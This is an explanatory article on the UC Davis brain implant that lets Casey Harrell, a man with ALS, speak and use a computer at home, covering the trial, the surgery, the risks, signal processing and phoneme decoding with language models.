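# The UC Davis brain implant that lets a man with ALS speak and use a computer at home

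## The patient, the study and what it reported

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into words or computer commands. On 15 June 2026, a team led from the University of California, Davis, reported in the journal *Nature Medicine* that Casey Harrell, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), had used one at home for more than 3,800 hours to speak through a computer and to operate it. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and it has left Harrell paralysed, with speech that strangers cannot understand. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report word accuracy above 99% when Harrell tried to say test sentences shown on a screen. Accuracy in his everyday conversation was not consistently as high.

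Press coverage tended to merge the accuracy result with Harrell's independent use of the system. The headline of The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* linked the 99% figure to full-time work and the absence of researchers, and the article described all of this as taking place over two years. But the 99% figure comes from scheduled research sessions, and Harrell could use the system without a researcher only from the 281st day after his surgery, which leaves 397 days of the reported data, a little over one year. UC Davis Health's announcement, *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, linked the accuracy figure to controlled testing and credited Brown University and the Mass General Brigham Neuroscience Institute as partners.

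### ALS and speech

ALS kills motor neurons, the nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord that control voluntary movement and breathing. Without their signals, muscles weaken, twitch and waste away. According to *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, most people with the disease die of respiratory failure within three to five years of the first symptoms, though about one in ten live for ten years or more. No treatment stops or reverses the disease.

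Speaking requires closely timed movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Most people with ALS eventually develop dysarthria, speech that is hard or impossible to understand because the muscles that produce it are weak. ALS attacks both the upper motor neurons, which run down from the brain, and the lower motor neurons, which run out to the muscles, so the dysarthria involves both muscle stiffness and slackness. *To Treat or Not to Treat*, a review of speech treatment in ALS, lists the typical signs as imprecise consonants, a nasal and harsh voice, and a slower rate of speech.

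How soon people with ALS lose their speech depends a good deal on where the disease starts. *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, an analysis of 166 people, found that speech fell below 85% intelligibility at about 32 months in those whose first symptoms were in the mouth and throat. Most of those with spinal onset, which typically shows first in the limbs, still had functional speech at 60 months. Harrell lost the ability to walk first, then the use of a mouse and keyboard, and finally his speech, which looks like the slower course.

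People with ALS can usually still reason, remember and understand, although some have trouble with language or decisions and some develop a form of dementia. Harrell's mind stayed clear, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). The team's first paper on him, *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), reports that he scored 27 out of 27 on a short test of cognition throughout the eight months after his surgery.

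A speech BCI needs the speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs the speech muscles, to keep producing commands after the muscles have stopped responding. In many people with paralysis, it does. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) describes the brain tissue behind movement and speech as intact but disconnected from the nerves and muscles. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence of this in a participant who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. The participant's brain activity still carried a detailed pattern for each speech sound years after paralysis.

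"Intact" is a slightly strong word for the cortex in ALS, because the disease kills motor neurons in the brain too, which a spinal cord injury does not. Vansteensel and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, point out that the brain shrinks progressively in ALS, especially the motor cortex, so the signals a BCI relies on may change as the illness advances. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, a long-term study with electrodes laid on the brain's surface, reports that performance held steady while the disease progressed slowly. The durability of the signal still has to be measured in each patient.

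### What the system consists of

A BCI bypasses the damaged route by detecting the command in the brain and sending it to a computer instead of a muscle. Harrell's is intracortical, meaning that its electrodes sit inside the cortex. Surgeons placed four microelectrode arrays, small chips with 64 needle-like electrodes each, in his speech motor cortex. Wires run under the scalp from the arrays to two connectors fixed to his skull, and cables run from there to computers on a wheeled cart. Trained programs on those computers, called decoders, turn the recorded activity into speech sounds, cursor movements or mouse clicks. A language model, which estimates which sequences of words are likely, assembles the speech sounds into sentences. The words appear on a monitor and can be read aloud by a synthetic voice built to resemble Harrell's voice before ALS. An eye tracker lets him press on-screen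 buttons by looking at them. Harrell has to try to speak, and the system does not pick up silent thoughts in general. In Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again*, Sergey Stavisky, one of the two leaders of the research, describes the signal it uses as the brain's attempt to send commands to the muscles.

### Casey Harrell

Harrell had worked for many years in climate advocacy and was a new father when he learned that he had ALS. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, an essay by Harrell and the researcher Nicholas Card, gives conflicting dates for the diagnosis. Card puts it in 2020. Harrell, who wrote his share through the implant, says he heard about the trial in May 2023, just after the fourth anniversary of his diagnosis, which points to the spring of 2019. His symptoms had begun more than a year before either date. He was ineligible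 for most trials because he had outlived most people with the disease, but this one would take him, and he enrolled in 2023, aged 45. The team's papers refer to him by the code name T15.

By then he could not walk, and he depended on other people to steer his electric wheelchair and to dress, feed and wash him. He scored 23 on the standard scale of function in ALS, which runs from 48 down to 0. He could still move his eyes and neck, and he needed help breathing only at night.

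Harrell could still make sound in a quiet, nasal monotone, but only people who spent their days with him could make out words. His oral movements received the lowest of five grades on a formal test of dysarthria. He had two ways to communicate. A trained interpreter could repeat what he had said. This averaged 6.8 correct words per minute but varied widely. Or he could type letter by letter with a head mouse, a pointer that follows the movement of the head, at 6.3 words per minute. English conversation runs at about 160. At Harrell's speed, a fifteen-word sentence took more than two minutes, and the conversation had usually moved on by the time he finished.

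Both methods also depended on muscles he was losing. Harrell writes that even his assistant was finding him harder to understand, and that without a voice he expected to lose his livelihood and his contact with society. He recalls waking one day unable to sing to his daughter, then two years old. Those fears weighed in his decision to have brain surgery, as did curiosity about the science. The more he read about earlier participants, the closer the technology seemed to a breakthrough. Leigh Hochberg, the neurologist who directs the trial, has said its volunteers do not join in the hope of personal benefit, but Harrell describes more mixed motives.

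### What the team had already shown

The surgery took place in July 2023. Twenty-five days later, the team switched the system on and asked Harrell to attempt sentences from a 50-word vocabulary. He attempted 213 sentences in half an hour, and the researchers used the recordings to train the decoder. The decoder then got 99.6% of his words right. The researchers left the first block of live decoding out of the evaluation because Harrell wept with joy when his words appeared on the screen, and they stopped to let him and his family celebrate.

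A decoder limited to 50 words has few wrong words to choose from. In the second session the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, which covers most of English, and after another 260 training sentences accuracy was 90.2%. It reached 97.5% by the fifteenth session and stayed near that level through the eighty-fourth, more than eight months after the operation. Harrell was speaking at about 32 words per minute, roughly five times his earlier rate.

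This was a large improvement on the system Willett and colleagues had reported a year before, which got nearly one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of the same size, after almost 17 hours of training data. But the participants and the electrode placement also differed. Harrell has all four arrays in the strip of cortex that drives movement, while the earlier participant had two there. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from better software.

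Over those months, Harrell also used the system to say what he liked, producing 22,679 sentences in about 248 hours of conversation, messages and work. According to the results in the accepted manuscript, the 97.5% accuracy came from prompted sentences, although the manuscript's abstract attributes it to self-paced conversation. The published abstract of *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) reports the accuracy separately from the hours of conversation. The 99% reported in 2026 could also be mistaken for accuracy in conversation. To measure conversational accuracy, the researchers worked out the intended words of 925 sentences, partly by asking Harrell afterwards, and found 3.7% of words wrong. Harrell rated nearly all his conversational sentences, judging 52.9% correct and another 32.3% mostly correct.

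### The two gaps

The 2024 system was accurate, but Harrell could use it only when a researcher came to his house, connected the equipment and started the software. He had 84 sessions in 32 weeks, or between two and three a week, and on the other days he went back to the interpreter and the head mouse. The first aim of the 2026 study was to let him use the system without researchers.

Other groups had shown independent home use with simpler devices. Vansteensel and colleagues followed a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home to produce clicks for spelling words and calling a caregiver. Spelling with clicks is much slower than attempting to say whole sentences. As far as Card and colleagues know, nobody before them had shown independent daily use of an implant that decodes speech, or of one that both decodes speech and controls a computer.

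The second gap was keeping the system accurate over time. The signals that reach the electrodes shift, so a decoder trained on one week's recordings can do worse on the next. Most earlier systems had the user stop and repeat a training exercise, often daily. Harrell's had worked well for eight months, but with the people who built it watching. Over the 29 days that he devoted entirely to his own use, he asked for a recalibration three times because errors had become more frequent than he was used to. Each recalibration took about seven and a half minutes, which is a small nuisance when a researcher is present. A household that runs the system alone, for many hours a day and for more than a year, needs it to keep itself accurate with very little attention.

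### The BrainGate2 trial

Harrell takes part in BrainGate2, the current stage of a research programme that gave its first participants implants in the 2000s. For most of its history, the programme concentrated on attempted arm and hand movements, and it added speech only recently. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the trial under an investigational device exemption, a permit to test an unapproved device in people. The trial is open-label and not randomised, meaning that every participant receives the implant and everyone involved knows it.

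The trial's main purpose is to find out whether the implant is safe. UC Davis' *BrainGate2*, the university's page for recruits, lists its aims as preliminary safety information and proof of principle, with a planned enrolment of 27 people. For the primary outcome, the investigators count serious harms from the device that, within a year of surgery, force its removal, cause death or leave the participant permanently more disabled. A secondary aim is to learn whether people can control a computer with the implant.

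The trial's published safety record is encouraging but does not include Harrell. Rubin and colleagues covered the 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021, who had a combined 12,203 days with the devices. They counted 68 device-related adverse events. About half were skin problems around the incision or the connector on the skull, and six of the 68 were serious. No participant needed the device removed for safety reasons, and none died or suffered lasting disability because of it. Those participants had one or two arrays each, while Harrell has four.

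The 2026 paper reports none of the trial's primary outcomes. Card and colleagues say so explicitly and describe their results as scientific discoveries made with data from an ongoing trial. They chose their measures of speech accuracy before collecting data, which guards against picking a flattering one afterwards. But the trial has no comparison group for speech, and the paper has only one participant. Its speed and accuracy figures measure Harrell's performance with the device but not its safety, which BrainGate2 was set up to test.

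## Implanting the electrodes and recording from them

### Choosing the sites

Harrell's electrodes sit in the left precentral gyrus, a ridge of cortex that runs down the side of the brain just in front of a deep groove called the central sulcus. The ridge sends many of the commands for voluntary movement. Neuroscientists associate its upper part mainly with the arm and hand, and its lower part with the face, mouth and throat. The speech motor cortex lies in the middle and lower parts.

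The borders between areas vary from person to person, and a surgeon cannot see them on the brain's surface. To find them in Harrell, Card and colleagues first located the central sulcus on an MRI scan, according to their 2024 paper. They then used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while he completed sentences, named objects and silently thought of words. Language proved to be centred in the left half of his brain, although he is left-handed and left-handed people are more likely than others to have it centred in the right. Finally, the team matched his scans to an atlas from the Human Connectome Project, which divides the cortex into areas by combining several kinds of MRI.

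An earlier participant's results shaped the choice of areas. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues had placed two arrays in area 6v, the ventral premotor cortex, and two in area 44, part of Broca's area, which neurologists have long linked to speech. The arrays in 6v picked up detailed speech signals, but those in area 44 picked up very little. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) reports that decoding from area 44 was less than 12% accurate for the face movements, speech sounds and words tested.

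For Harrell, the team skipped Broca's area and aimed two arrays at area 6v, one towards the top (dorsal) and one towards the bottom (ventral). It used the other two to explore areas that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had recorded from with microelectrode arrays before. One went into area 55b, in the middle of the gyrus. The Human Connectome Project had linked this area to the representation of speech sounds. The other went into area 4, the primary motor cortex, which in humans often lies inside the central sulcus, largely out of reach of these arrays.

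### The operation

With the man under general anaesthesia, the surgeons made a 5 cm by 5 cm opening in his skull. Each array is a silicon square 3.2 mm on a side, with 64 needles in an eight-by-eight grid. The needles are 1.5 mm long, and each has a single recording site about 50 micrometres across, small enough to pick up one neuron or a few. Brain tissue is soft and dimples under slow pressure, so the surgeons used a pneumatic tool that drives the whole array in at high speed. They avoided the large blood vessels visible on the brain's surface.

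Each pair of arrays shares one of two connectors, titanium pedestals that the surgeons screwed to Harrell's skull and that stick out through the skin. Other wires above and below the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, supply a reference voltage.

The operation took five hours from first incision to closure, and Harrell went home on the third day. The manufacturer, Blackrock Neurotech, sold the team the devices but had no part in collecting the data or deciding what to publish.

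### What each array picked up

| Area | Position | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| 55b | Middle of the gyrus | One of the two best arrays for speech; almost nothing on cursor direction |
| Dorsal 6v | Upper ventral premotor cortex | Weak for speech; most of the signal for moving a cursor |
| 4 | Primary motor cortex | Less useful for speech than 55b and ventral 6v; some cursor information |
| Ventral 6v | Lower ventral premotor cortex | One of the two best arrays for speech; the best for loudness |

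The team had chosen all four sites for speech, but the array in dorsal 6v was unexpectedly useful for controlling a cursor. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, found that when Harrell imagined moving his hand and other body parts, a cursor decoder trained on that array alone did almost as well as one trained on all four. They caution that nobody yet knows whether other people have a similar patch of cortex in the same place, or whether surgeons could find it reliably.

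The brain areas under the arrays are only partly specialised. In *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, Srinivasan, Wairagkar and colleagues (2026) had Harrell attempt six words mimed, whispered, at normal volume and loudly. Of the individual neurons they could isolate, 65% changed their firing with both the word and the loudness, 23% with the word only and 8% with the loudness only. The loudness level could be decoded from every array with better than chance accuracy (25%), and ventral 6v alone reached 90%. Ventral 6v was also the best array for loudness in a second participant, a woman whose speech had been damaged by a stroke, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Harrell.

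### Penetrating electrodes or a surface grid

The main alternative to needles is a grid of flat contacts that surgeons lay on the surface of the brain, a technique called electrocorticography. Neurosurgeons already use such grids to find the source of epileptic seizures, so the procedure is familiar. The contacts are typically millimetres apart, and each picks up the combined activity of many cells. Much of the useful speech information lies in fast fluctuations at about 70 to 150 cycles per second, whose strength rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Neurons to Conversation* that a surface grid cannot resolve single neurons.

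Penetrating arrays can, but only over a very small area. Harrell's four arrays together cover about 41 square millimetres, whereas a surface grid can span much of the cortex involved in speech. A grid's placement can therefore be less precise. With penetrating arrays, a poor choice of site can waste half the electrodes, as it did in area 44.

Adding electrodes greatly improves accuracy when they are well placed. He, Siok and Wang report that doubling the number of electrodes nearly halved the error rate for Willett's participant. Harrell has twice as many electrodes in the precentral gyrus as that participant.

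It is harder to say how much the finer signal improves accuracy over a grid, because nobody has tested the two kinds of electrode side by side in comparable patients. Two systems from 2023 offer a rough comparison. According to Card and colleagues, a surface-grid system got 25.5% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, slightly worse than Willett's penetrating arrays with 125,000 words and a similar amount of training. That favours the penetrating arrays, since their vocabulary was some 120 times larger. But the grid was faster, at a median of 78 words per minute against 62, and the two systems had different users and software.

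Needle electrodes record a finer signal than surface grids, but they are more invasive because they enter brain tissue and can injure small blood vessels on the way in. A surface grid spares the tissue but still requires surgery. For grids under the dura, the review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of infection at roughly 1–3%, the risk of a bleed that causes symptoms at 0–4%, and the risk of permanent neurological damage below 1%.

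The other long-standing objection to penetrating arrays has been that they may not last. The brain reacts to the needles as foreign bodies, they shift slightly as the brain moves, and electrodes can fail, so the signal can deteriorate over months or years. Surface grids have a good record of durability. He and colleagues cite a participant who used one to issue commands for three months without recalibration, but that system only had to distinguish a small set of commands, which is much easier than decoding open speech. Harrell's arrays are strong evidence that needles can last too. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect neural firing more than 19 months after surgery, though his decoder also kept adjusting to changes in the signal.

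### From voltage to numbers

Neurons communicate with spikes, brief electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a small dip in voltage, mixed with slower brain waves, spikes from more distant cells and electrical noise. The system has to separate the spikes from the rest of the signal fast enough to keep up with speech.

The recording hardware first removes frequencies below 0.3 Hz and above 7,500 Hz. It then measures the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second, in steps of a quarter of a microvolt. This produces 7.68 million measurements a second, which a computer processes in one-millisecond batches of 30 measurements per electrode.

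The software next keeps only frequencies between 250 and 5,000 Hz, a band that excludes the slow waves and contains most of the energy in a spike. The filter runs over the data both forwards and backwards, which avoids shifting the spikes in time but can distort the edges of such a short window. To limit the distortion, the software pads each window with the previous millisecond of data on one side and an average value on the other.

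Some noise, such as interference from nearby equipment, reaches many electrodes at once. To remove it, the software predicts the voltage at each electrode from the voltages at the others on the same array and subtracts the prediction. This removes most of the shared signal and leaves the local spikes. At the start of each session, Harrell repeatedly attempts to say a few words so that the software can set the weights for this step. The software then updates the weights after every block of recording.

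Card and colleagues then extract two features from each electrode:

- **Threshold crossings** count probable spikes. The software calculates the electrode's root-mean-square voltage, a measure of its typical size: square the voltages, average them and take the square root. It sets a threshold at −4.5 times that value and registers a crossing in any millisecond in which the voltage drops that far. If the root-mean-square voltage were 10 microvolts, for example, the threshold would be −45 microvolts. The threshold is negative because a spike shows up outside the cell mainly as a dip.
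- **Spike-band power** measures how strong the filtered signal is overall. The software squares the voltage and averages it over the millisecond, with a cap of 12,500 square microvolts so that a burst of interference cannot swamp everything else.

The factor of 4.5 is a compromise between excluding noise and detecting small spikes. Random noise alone would dip that low only about once every ten seconds, so most crossings on an active electrode come from real spikes. A stricter threshold would miss more of the small ones. Spike-band power captures some of the activity that the threshold misses, because many weak spikes from more distant neurons can raise the power even if none of them crosses the threshold.

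For speech, the software groups the results into 20-millisecond bins, adding up the crossings and averaging the power. Each bin holds 512 numbers, two for each of the 256 electrodes. At 50 bins a second, the speech decoder receives 25,600 numbers a second, one three-hundredth of the original rate. The steps from filtering to feature extraction take less than a millisecond for each millisecond of data, so they add almost nothing to the delay before words appear.

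The two features overlap a good deal. In the loudness experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues reached 94.9% accuracy with both and 93.8% with spike-band power alone. Singer-Clark and colleagues also concluded that power alone would have been enough for the cursor. For speech, though, Willett's team had found that using both worked better.

An electrode may pick up several neurons, and the software pools their signals, so neither feature identifies which neuron fired. This loses some detail, but it means the system does not have to track individual cells, which can drop out of the recording over time.

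Harrell can still make sound, so the electrodes could have picked up vibrations from his voice, and the decoder could have relied partly on them. The researchers looked for traces of sound or vibration in the recordings and found none. The decoder also uses no microphone. Harrell later came to use the system mostly by mouthing words silently, which makes the vibration explanation even less plausible.

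### What can go wrong

The best evidence on the risks is still the BrainGate trial's interim record for its first 14 implant recipients. Rubin and colleagues counted 68 adverse events related to the device and 274 unrelated to it, which were mostly problems common in people with paralysis, such as urinary infections and pneumonia. Participants had a median of two device-related events each, although one had 17. Device-related events occurred at a rate of 5.6 per 1,000 days with an implant, including 0.5 serious ones.

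A connector that passes through the skin creates a risk of infection. About half of the events were skin problems, often caused by carers cleaning the site too vigorously. One participant developed a local skin infection, which cleared up with oral antibiotics. No participant had an infection in the brain or bone.

Infections at the connector can be more serious. *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes a separate trial whose only participant developed a scalp infection at one pedestal within three months, despite regular cleaning and antibiotic ointment. The surgeons had been unable to close the skin fully around the base. A fully implanted wireless device would remove this route for infection.

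Bleeding and seizures were rarer. In one BrainGate participant, the surgeons noticed about two millilitres of blood around an array during the operation, and four days later he had two seizures. Another participant had one seizure on the fourth day, after missing two doses of preventive medication. Both men had earlier brain injuries, which probably raised their risk. Neither had another seizure. The trial now gives every participant a week of anti-seizure medication after surgery.

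A third man, who had no history of seizures, had a prolonged, life-threatening seizure more than 18 months after his operation. His doctors never established the cause, although the seizure activity seemed to start in the temporal lobe, away from the array. He recovered and returned to the research about four months later. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* finds no evidence that the devices caused epileptic activity. That conclusion is fair for this case but too reassuring about the two seizures that occurred within days of surgery.

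Signals can also fail without harming the patient. In one early participant, wire connections inside the pedestal broke, and the investigators traced the damage to how the device had been sterilised. They repaired the connections with conductive glue, but the signal dropped again a few months later. Another participant's carers accidentally knocked his pedestal against a headrest while putting him to bed. Much of the signal returned within a month, but it varied more from day to day than before.

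Removing an array also carries some risk. Five participants had theirs removed after leaving the trial, and a small piece of one woman's brain surface came away with the array. She had no symptoms and went home the next day.

Rubin and colleagues judge this record comparable to that of deep brain stimulators, which doctors routinely implant for movement disorders and which cause infections in about 3–5% of patients. But 14 participants observed for a combined 33 years are too few to settle the matter. The investigators calculate that they had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling in the normal rate of brain infections. By a standard statistical rule, no infections in 33 years is compatible with a true rate as high as 9% a year. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review from October 2026, still relies on these figures.

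Little safety information has been published about Harrell. The team's 2024 paper reports no serious adverse events from the surgery. He had pain at the incision, and the muscle spasms he had already been having for months became more frequent for a while. His speech did not get measurably worse after the operation, which matters because surgeons had inserted 256 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls speech.

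The main text of the 2026 paper gives no count of adverse events over the 678 days, and Card and colleagues say they did not systematically assess wear on the device. At the average rate among the earlier participants, a person would have about four device-related events in that time, most of them minor. Harrell used the device almost every day, so a long medical interruption is unlikely, but he could have had a skin infection treated at home without affecting the usage figures.

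## Turning brain signals into sentences

The speech decoder receives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds and turns them into English. A neural network first converts them into probabilities for speech sounds. Language models then search for the words that best fit those sounds.

### Why the system decodes sounds

A decoder could learn to recognise whole words instead, which works well for a short list, but it would need recorded examples of every word. At 30 words per minute, saying each of the system's 125,000 words ten times would have taken Harrell almost 700 hours.

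American English has only 39 phonemes, the basic sounds that make up its words, so a few hundred training sentences contain many examples of almost all of them. Once the network can recognise the phonemes, the system can produce any word in its vocabulary, including words Harrell never attempted during training. To label the training sentences, Card and colleagues look up each word in Carnegie Mellon University's pronouncing dictionary, and a separate program works out the pronunciation of words the dictionary lacks.

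Phonemes also suit the part of the brain where the electrodes sit. Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) point out in *Decoding the decoder* that activity in the speech motor cortex should mainly reflect how a person plans and makes mouth movements, and much less the meaning of what they say. A phoneme requires roughly the same movements in every word that contains it.

According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, decoders that target low-level units may be more vulnerable to noise and drifting signals, but those that target words or meanings may let the language model override the brain signal.

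Because the system decodes phonemes, it must rely on its language models to distinguish words that sound the same, such as "air" and "heir." It also cannot output a word outside its vocabulary, such as an unusual surname. Harrell can enter these words by switching to a spelling mode and attempting to say the letters one by one.

### Probabilities for 41 classes

Before the data reach the network, the software puts all 512 features on a common scale. It subtracts each feature's average and divides by its variability, both calculated from the last 5 to 20 attempts at speech. It then smooths each feature by averaging neighbouring time bins, giving the nearest ones the most weight.

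Every 80 milliseconds, the network outputs 41 probabilities that add up to 1. Thirty-nine are for the phonemes and one is for silence, such as the gap between two words. The last is for a "blank", which means no new sound begins at that step. At Harrell's average speed of 56 words per minute, a word takes just over a second, so the network produces about 13 sets of probabilities for it. Most words have far fewer than 13 phonemes.

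This complicates training because the researchers know which sentence Harrell tried to say, but not when he tried to make each sound. With a healthy speaker, they could work out the timing from an audio recording. Harrell's speech is too indistinct for that, and when he mouths words silently, there is no sound to record.

### Training without timings

The researchers get round this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method widely used in speech recognition. It needs only the correct sequence of sounds. CTC collapses a long string of outputs into a short one by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks.

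The word "cat" has the phonemes K, AE (the vowel) and T. If a dash stands for a blank, six outputs might be K K – AE T T. Merging identical neighbours gives K – AE T, and deleting the blank gives K AE T. The string – K AE AE – T gives the same word, as do many others.

CTC adds up the probabilities of all the strings that collapse to the right answer. Suppose the network produces only four outputs for "cat", with these invented probabilities:

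- First output: K 0.7, blank 0.3
- Second output: AE 0.6, K 0.2, blank 0.2
- Third output: AE 0.5, T 0.3, blank 0.2
- Fourth output: T 0.9, blank 0.1

Seven strings of length four collapse to "cat". The probability of each is the product of its four entries.

| String | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| K K AE T | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.063 |
| K AE AE T | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.189 |
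| K AE T T | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.113 |
| – K AE T | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.027 |
| K – AE T | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.063 |
| K AE – T | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.076 |
| K AE T – | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.013 |

The network gives "cat" a total probability of about 0.54, even though no single string has more than 0.19. Training adjusts the network to raise this total, so the researchers never have to specify which of the seven timings is right. Strictly, training lowers the negative logarithm of the total, which is 0.61 here and would fall to 0.11 if the total rose to 0.9.

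With 13 outputs, 8,008 different strings collapse to "cat", and for a whole sentence there are far too many to add up one by one. But many strings share the same beginning, so the algorithm keeps the calculation manageable by adding up the shared parts once and reusing the result.

The blank also keeps repeated sounds separate. "Bookcase" has two K sounds in a row, which the merging step would turn into one if there were no blank between them.

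Olak and colleagues explain that CTC treats the outputs at different moments as independent of one another, given the brain data. This is a weakness because the method itself doesn't stop the network from producing a string of sounds that no English word contains, so later stages have to correct such errors.

### From a recurrent network to a transformer

For most of the study, the phoneme decoder was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a signal step by step and carries a memory forward. It had five layers, each with 768 gated recurrent units, which learn how much of the old memory to keep or replace at each step. Every 80 milliseconds, the network produced a new output from this memory and the latest 280 milliseconds of data (14 bins), so successive windows overlapped.

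Around day 600, the team replaced the RNN with a transformer, a network that weighs all earlier parts of a signal at once. A transformer can refer directly to the start of a sentence, while an RNN has to compress everything useful about the start into its memory and preserve it through every later step. Harrell's transformer has 12 blocks, each of which repeats this weighing on the results of the block before. It is causal, meaning it uses only past data, so it can run while he is still speaking.

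Brain signals shift between sessions, so both networks adjust for the day. The RNN passed each day's data through an input layer specific to that day, which could combine the features in new ways as well as rescale them. The transformer only adds a learned offset, a set of numbers fixed for that day. Card and colleagues found by trial that this simpler correction worked better with the transformer.

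The team trained the transformer on all the labelled data collected so far, including prompted sentences and sentences from Harrell's own conversations that he had confirmed as correct. Training took 24 to 36 hours on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. The network went through 400,000 to 600,000 batches of 96 sentences, with 16 sentences from each of six randomly chosen days. Each of the RNN's batches had come from a single session. Mixing days pushes the network towards patterns that hold from one day to the next. Fine-tuning of both networks continues while Harrell uses the system.

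During training, the software adds random noise and constant shifts to the brain data so that the network does not rely on details that change between recordings. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, using a different network trained on recordings of Harrell that the UC Davis team had released. When they trained it without noise and other artificial distortions, its character error rate rose from 23.8% to 39.6%.

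Card and colleagues describe the transformer as more accurate than the earlier network, but they did not run a formal test in which Harrell switched back and forth between the two. The training data was growing and the team was changing other parts of the system, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network. The supplement, which dates the change to day 602, quotes Harrell as answering "a resounding yes" when asked whether decoding had improved. He said the system was getting more of the difficult words right.

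A transformer also made fewer errors than an RNN on another person's data. Olak and colleagues built both models with the same input stage, using recordings of the participant in Willett and colleagues' 2023 study. The RNN got 17.4% of phonemes wrong and the transformer 14.8%. But their transformer could use the whole sentence, and it generated phonemes one after another without CTC, so the improvement may not carry over to Harrell's design.

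One of the journal's reviewers was surprised that such a big change had not caused even a temporary drop in performance. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers reply that Harrell kept speaking in the same way and that the language models stayed the same. They had also tested the new network on recordings and in research sessions first. A new decoder can disrupt cursor control because the user constantly makes small corrections in response to the cursor's movement, but Harrell's speech depends much less on what appears on the screen.

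### From sounds to words

Phoneme probabilities alone produce poor text. Olak and colleagues' best network got 14.3% of phonemes wrong. If the errors fell at random, a four-phoneme word would be entirely correct only about 54% of the time. The language models correct many of these errors using learnt information about which words exist and which tend to go together.

While Harrell is speaking, the system uses an n-gram model, a large table of how often short sequences of words occur. After "turn on the", for example, "light" is much more likely than "lied". In a procedure called beam search, the software keeps a shortlist of possible sentences, extends each one as new phonemes arrive, and drops those whose sounds do not match or whose words rarely occur together. The screen shows the best candidate so far.

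When Harrell finishes, the system goes over the whole utterance again. The *Peer Review File* gives the steps:

1. The software rescales and smooths the brain data again, with updated averages.
2. The phoneme network processes the data a second time.
3. The language stage repeats its search with the new probabilities.
4. A larger n-gram model, which keeps the rare word sequences that the running version leaves out, produces the 100 most likely sentences.
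5. A large language model, the type of program behind modern chatbots, scores each candidate for how plausible it is as a sentence, and the system picks a winner.

An n-gram model covers only a few words at a time, so it can miss a mismatch between the beginning and end of a sentence. The large language model evaluates the whole sentence, but applying it to every possible sentence would be too slow, so it is given a shortlist.

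From day 361, the large language model also received Harrell's recent sentences. This helps when the right word depends on the topic. If he has just been talking about baking, "flour" is a better guess than "flower". His recent sentences also appear on the screen, so that someone joining the conversation can see what it is about.

Language models of this kind need a lot of memory, and one of the four computers on Harrell's cart runs only the language model. In *MAS-BIT*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a similar pipeline for his released recordings, and it took up more than 330 gigabytes. Their own alternative needed about a tenth of that, which could make a portable version easier to build.

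### One sentence from start to finish

Harrell once used the system to say "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot", which he rated as correct. The sentence has 11 words and 35 phonemes. At his average speed, saying it would have taken about 12 seconds.

In that time, the electrodes supply some 300,000 numbers, and the phoneme network turns them into about 150 sets of 41 probabilities. For "can", successive outputs give the highest probability to K, then AE, then N, with blanks in between and silence afterwards. The n-gram model selects "can" because it fits these sounds and often begins a sentence, and the word appears on the screen while Harrell is already attempting the next one.

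The search keeps more than one option open because the same phonemes can fit different words. "Air" and "heir" sound the same, and both can follow "the." The next word, "conditioning," comes a second or so later and shows that "air" is right, because "air conditioning" is common and "heir conditioning" is not. If the screen had briefly shown "heir," the search could still correct it.

When Harrell stops, the system reprocesses the 12 seconds of data and produces its 100 candidates. Some differ by only a small word, as in "turn on that air conditioning". The large language model scores them, and the final text replaces the provisional version. Harrell can then rate or correct it and have the computer read it aloud.

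### How long it takes

Words reach the screen about 160 to 240 milliseconds after the corresponding brain activity. Smoothing accounts for 160 milliseconds of this lag, because the software averages the data around each moment and has to wait for the data that come just after it. The wait for the next output adds up to 80 milliseconds. Computing adds very little, since the phoneme network and the running language model each need less than a millisecond per step. A long word still cannot appear until Harrell has attempted enough of it.

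Finalising the sentence takes much longer. Card and colleagues timed this step for 47,929 of Harrell's own sentences with the RNN and 24,145 with the transformer.

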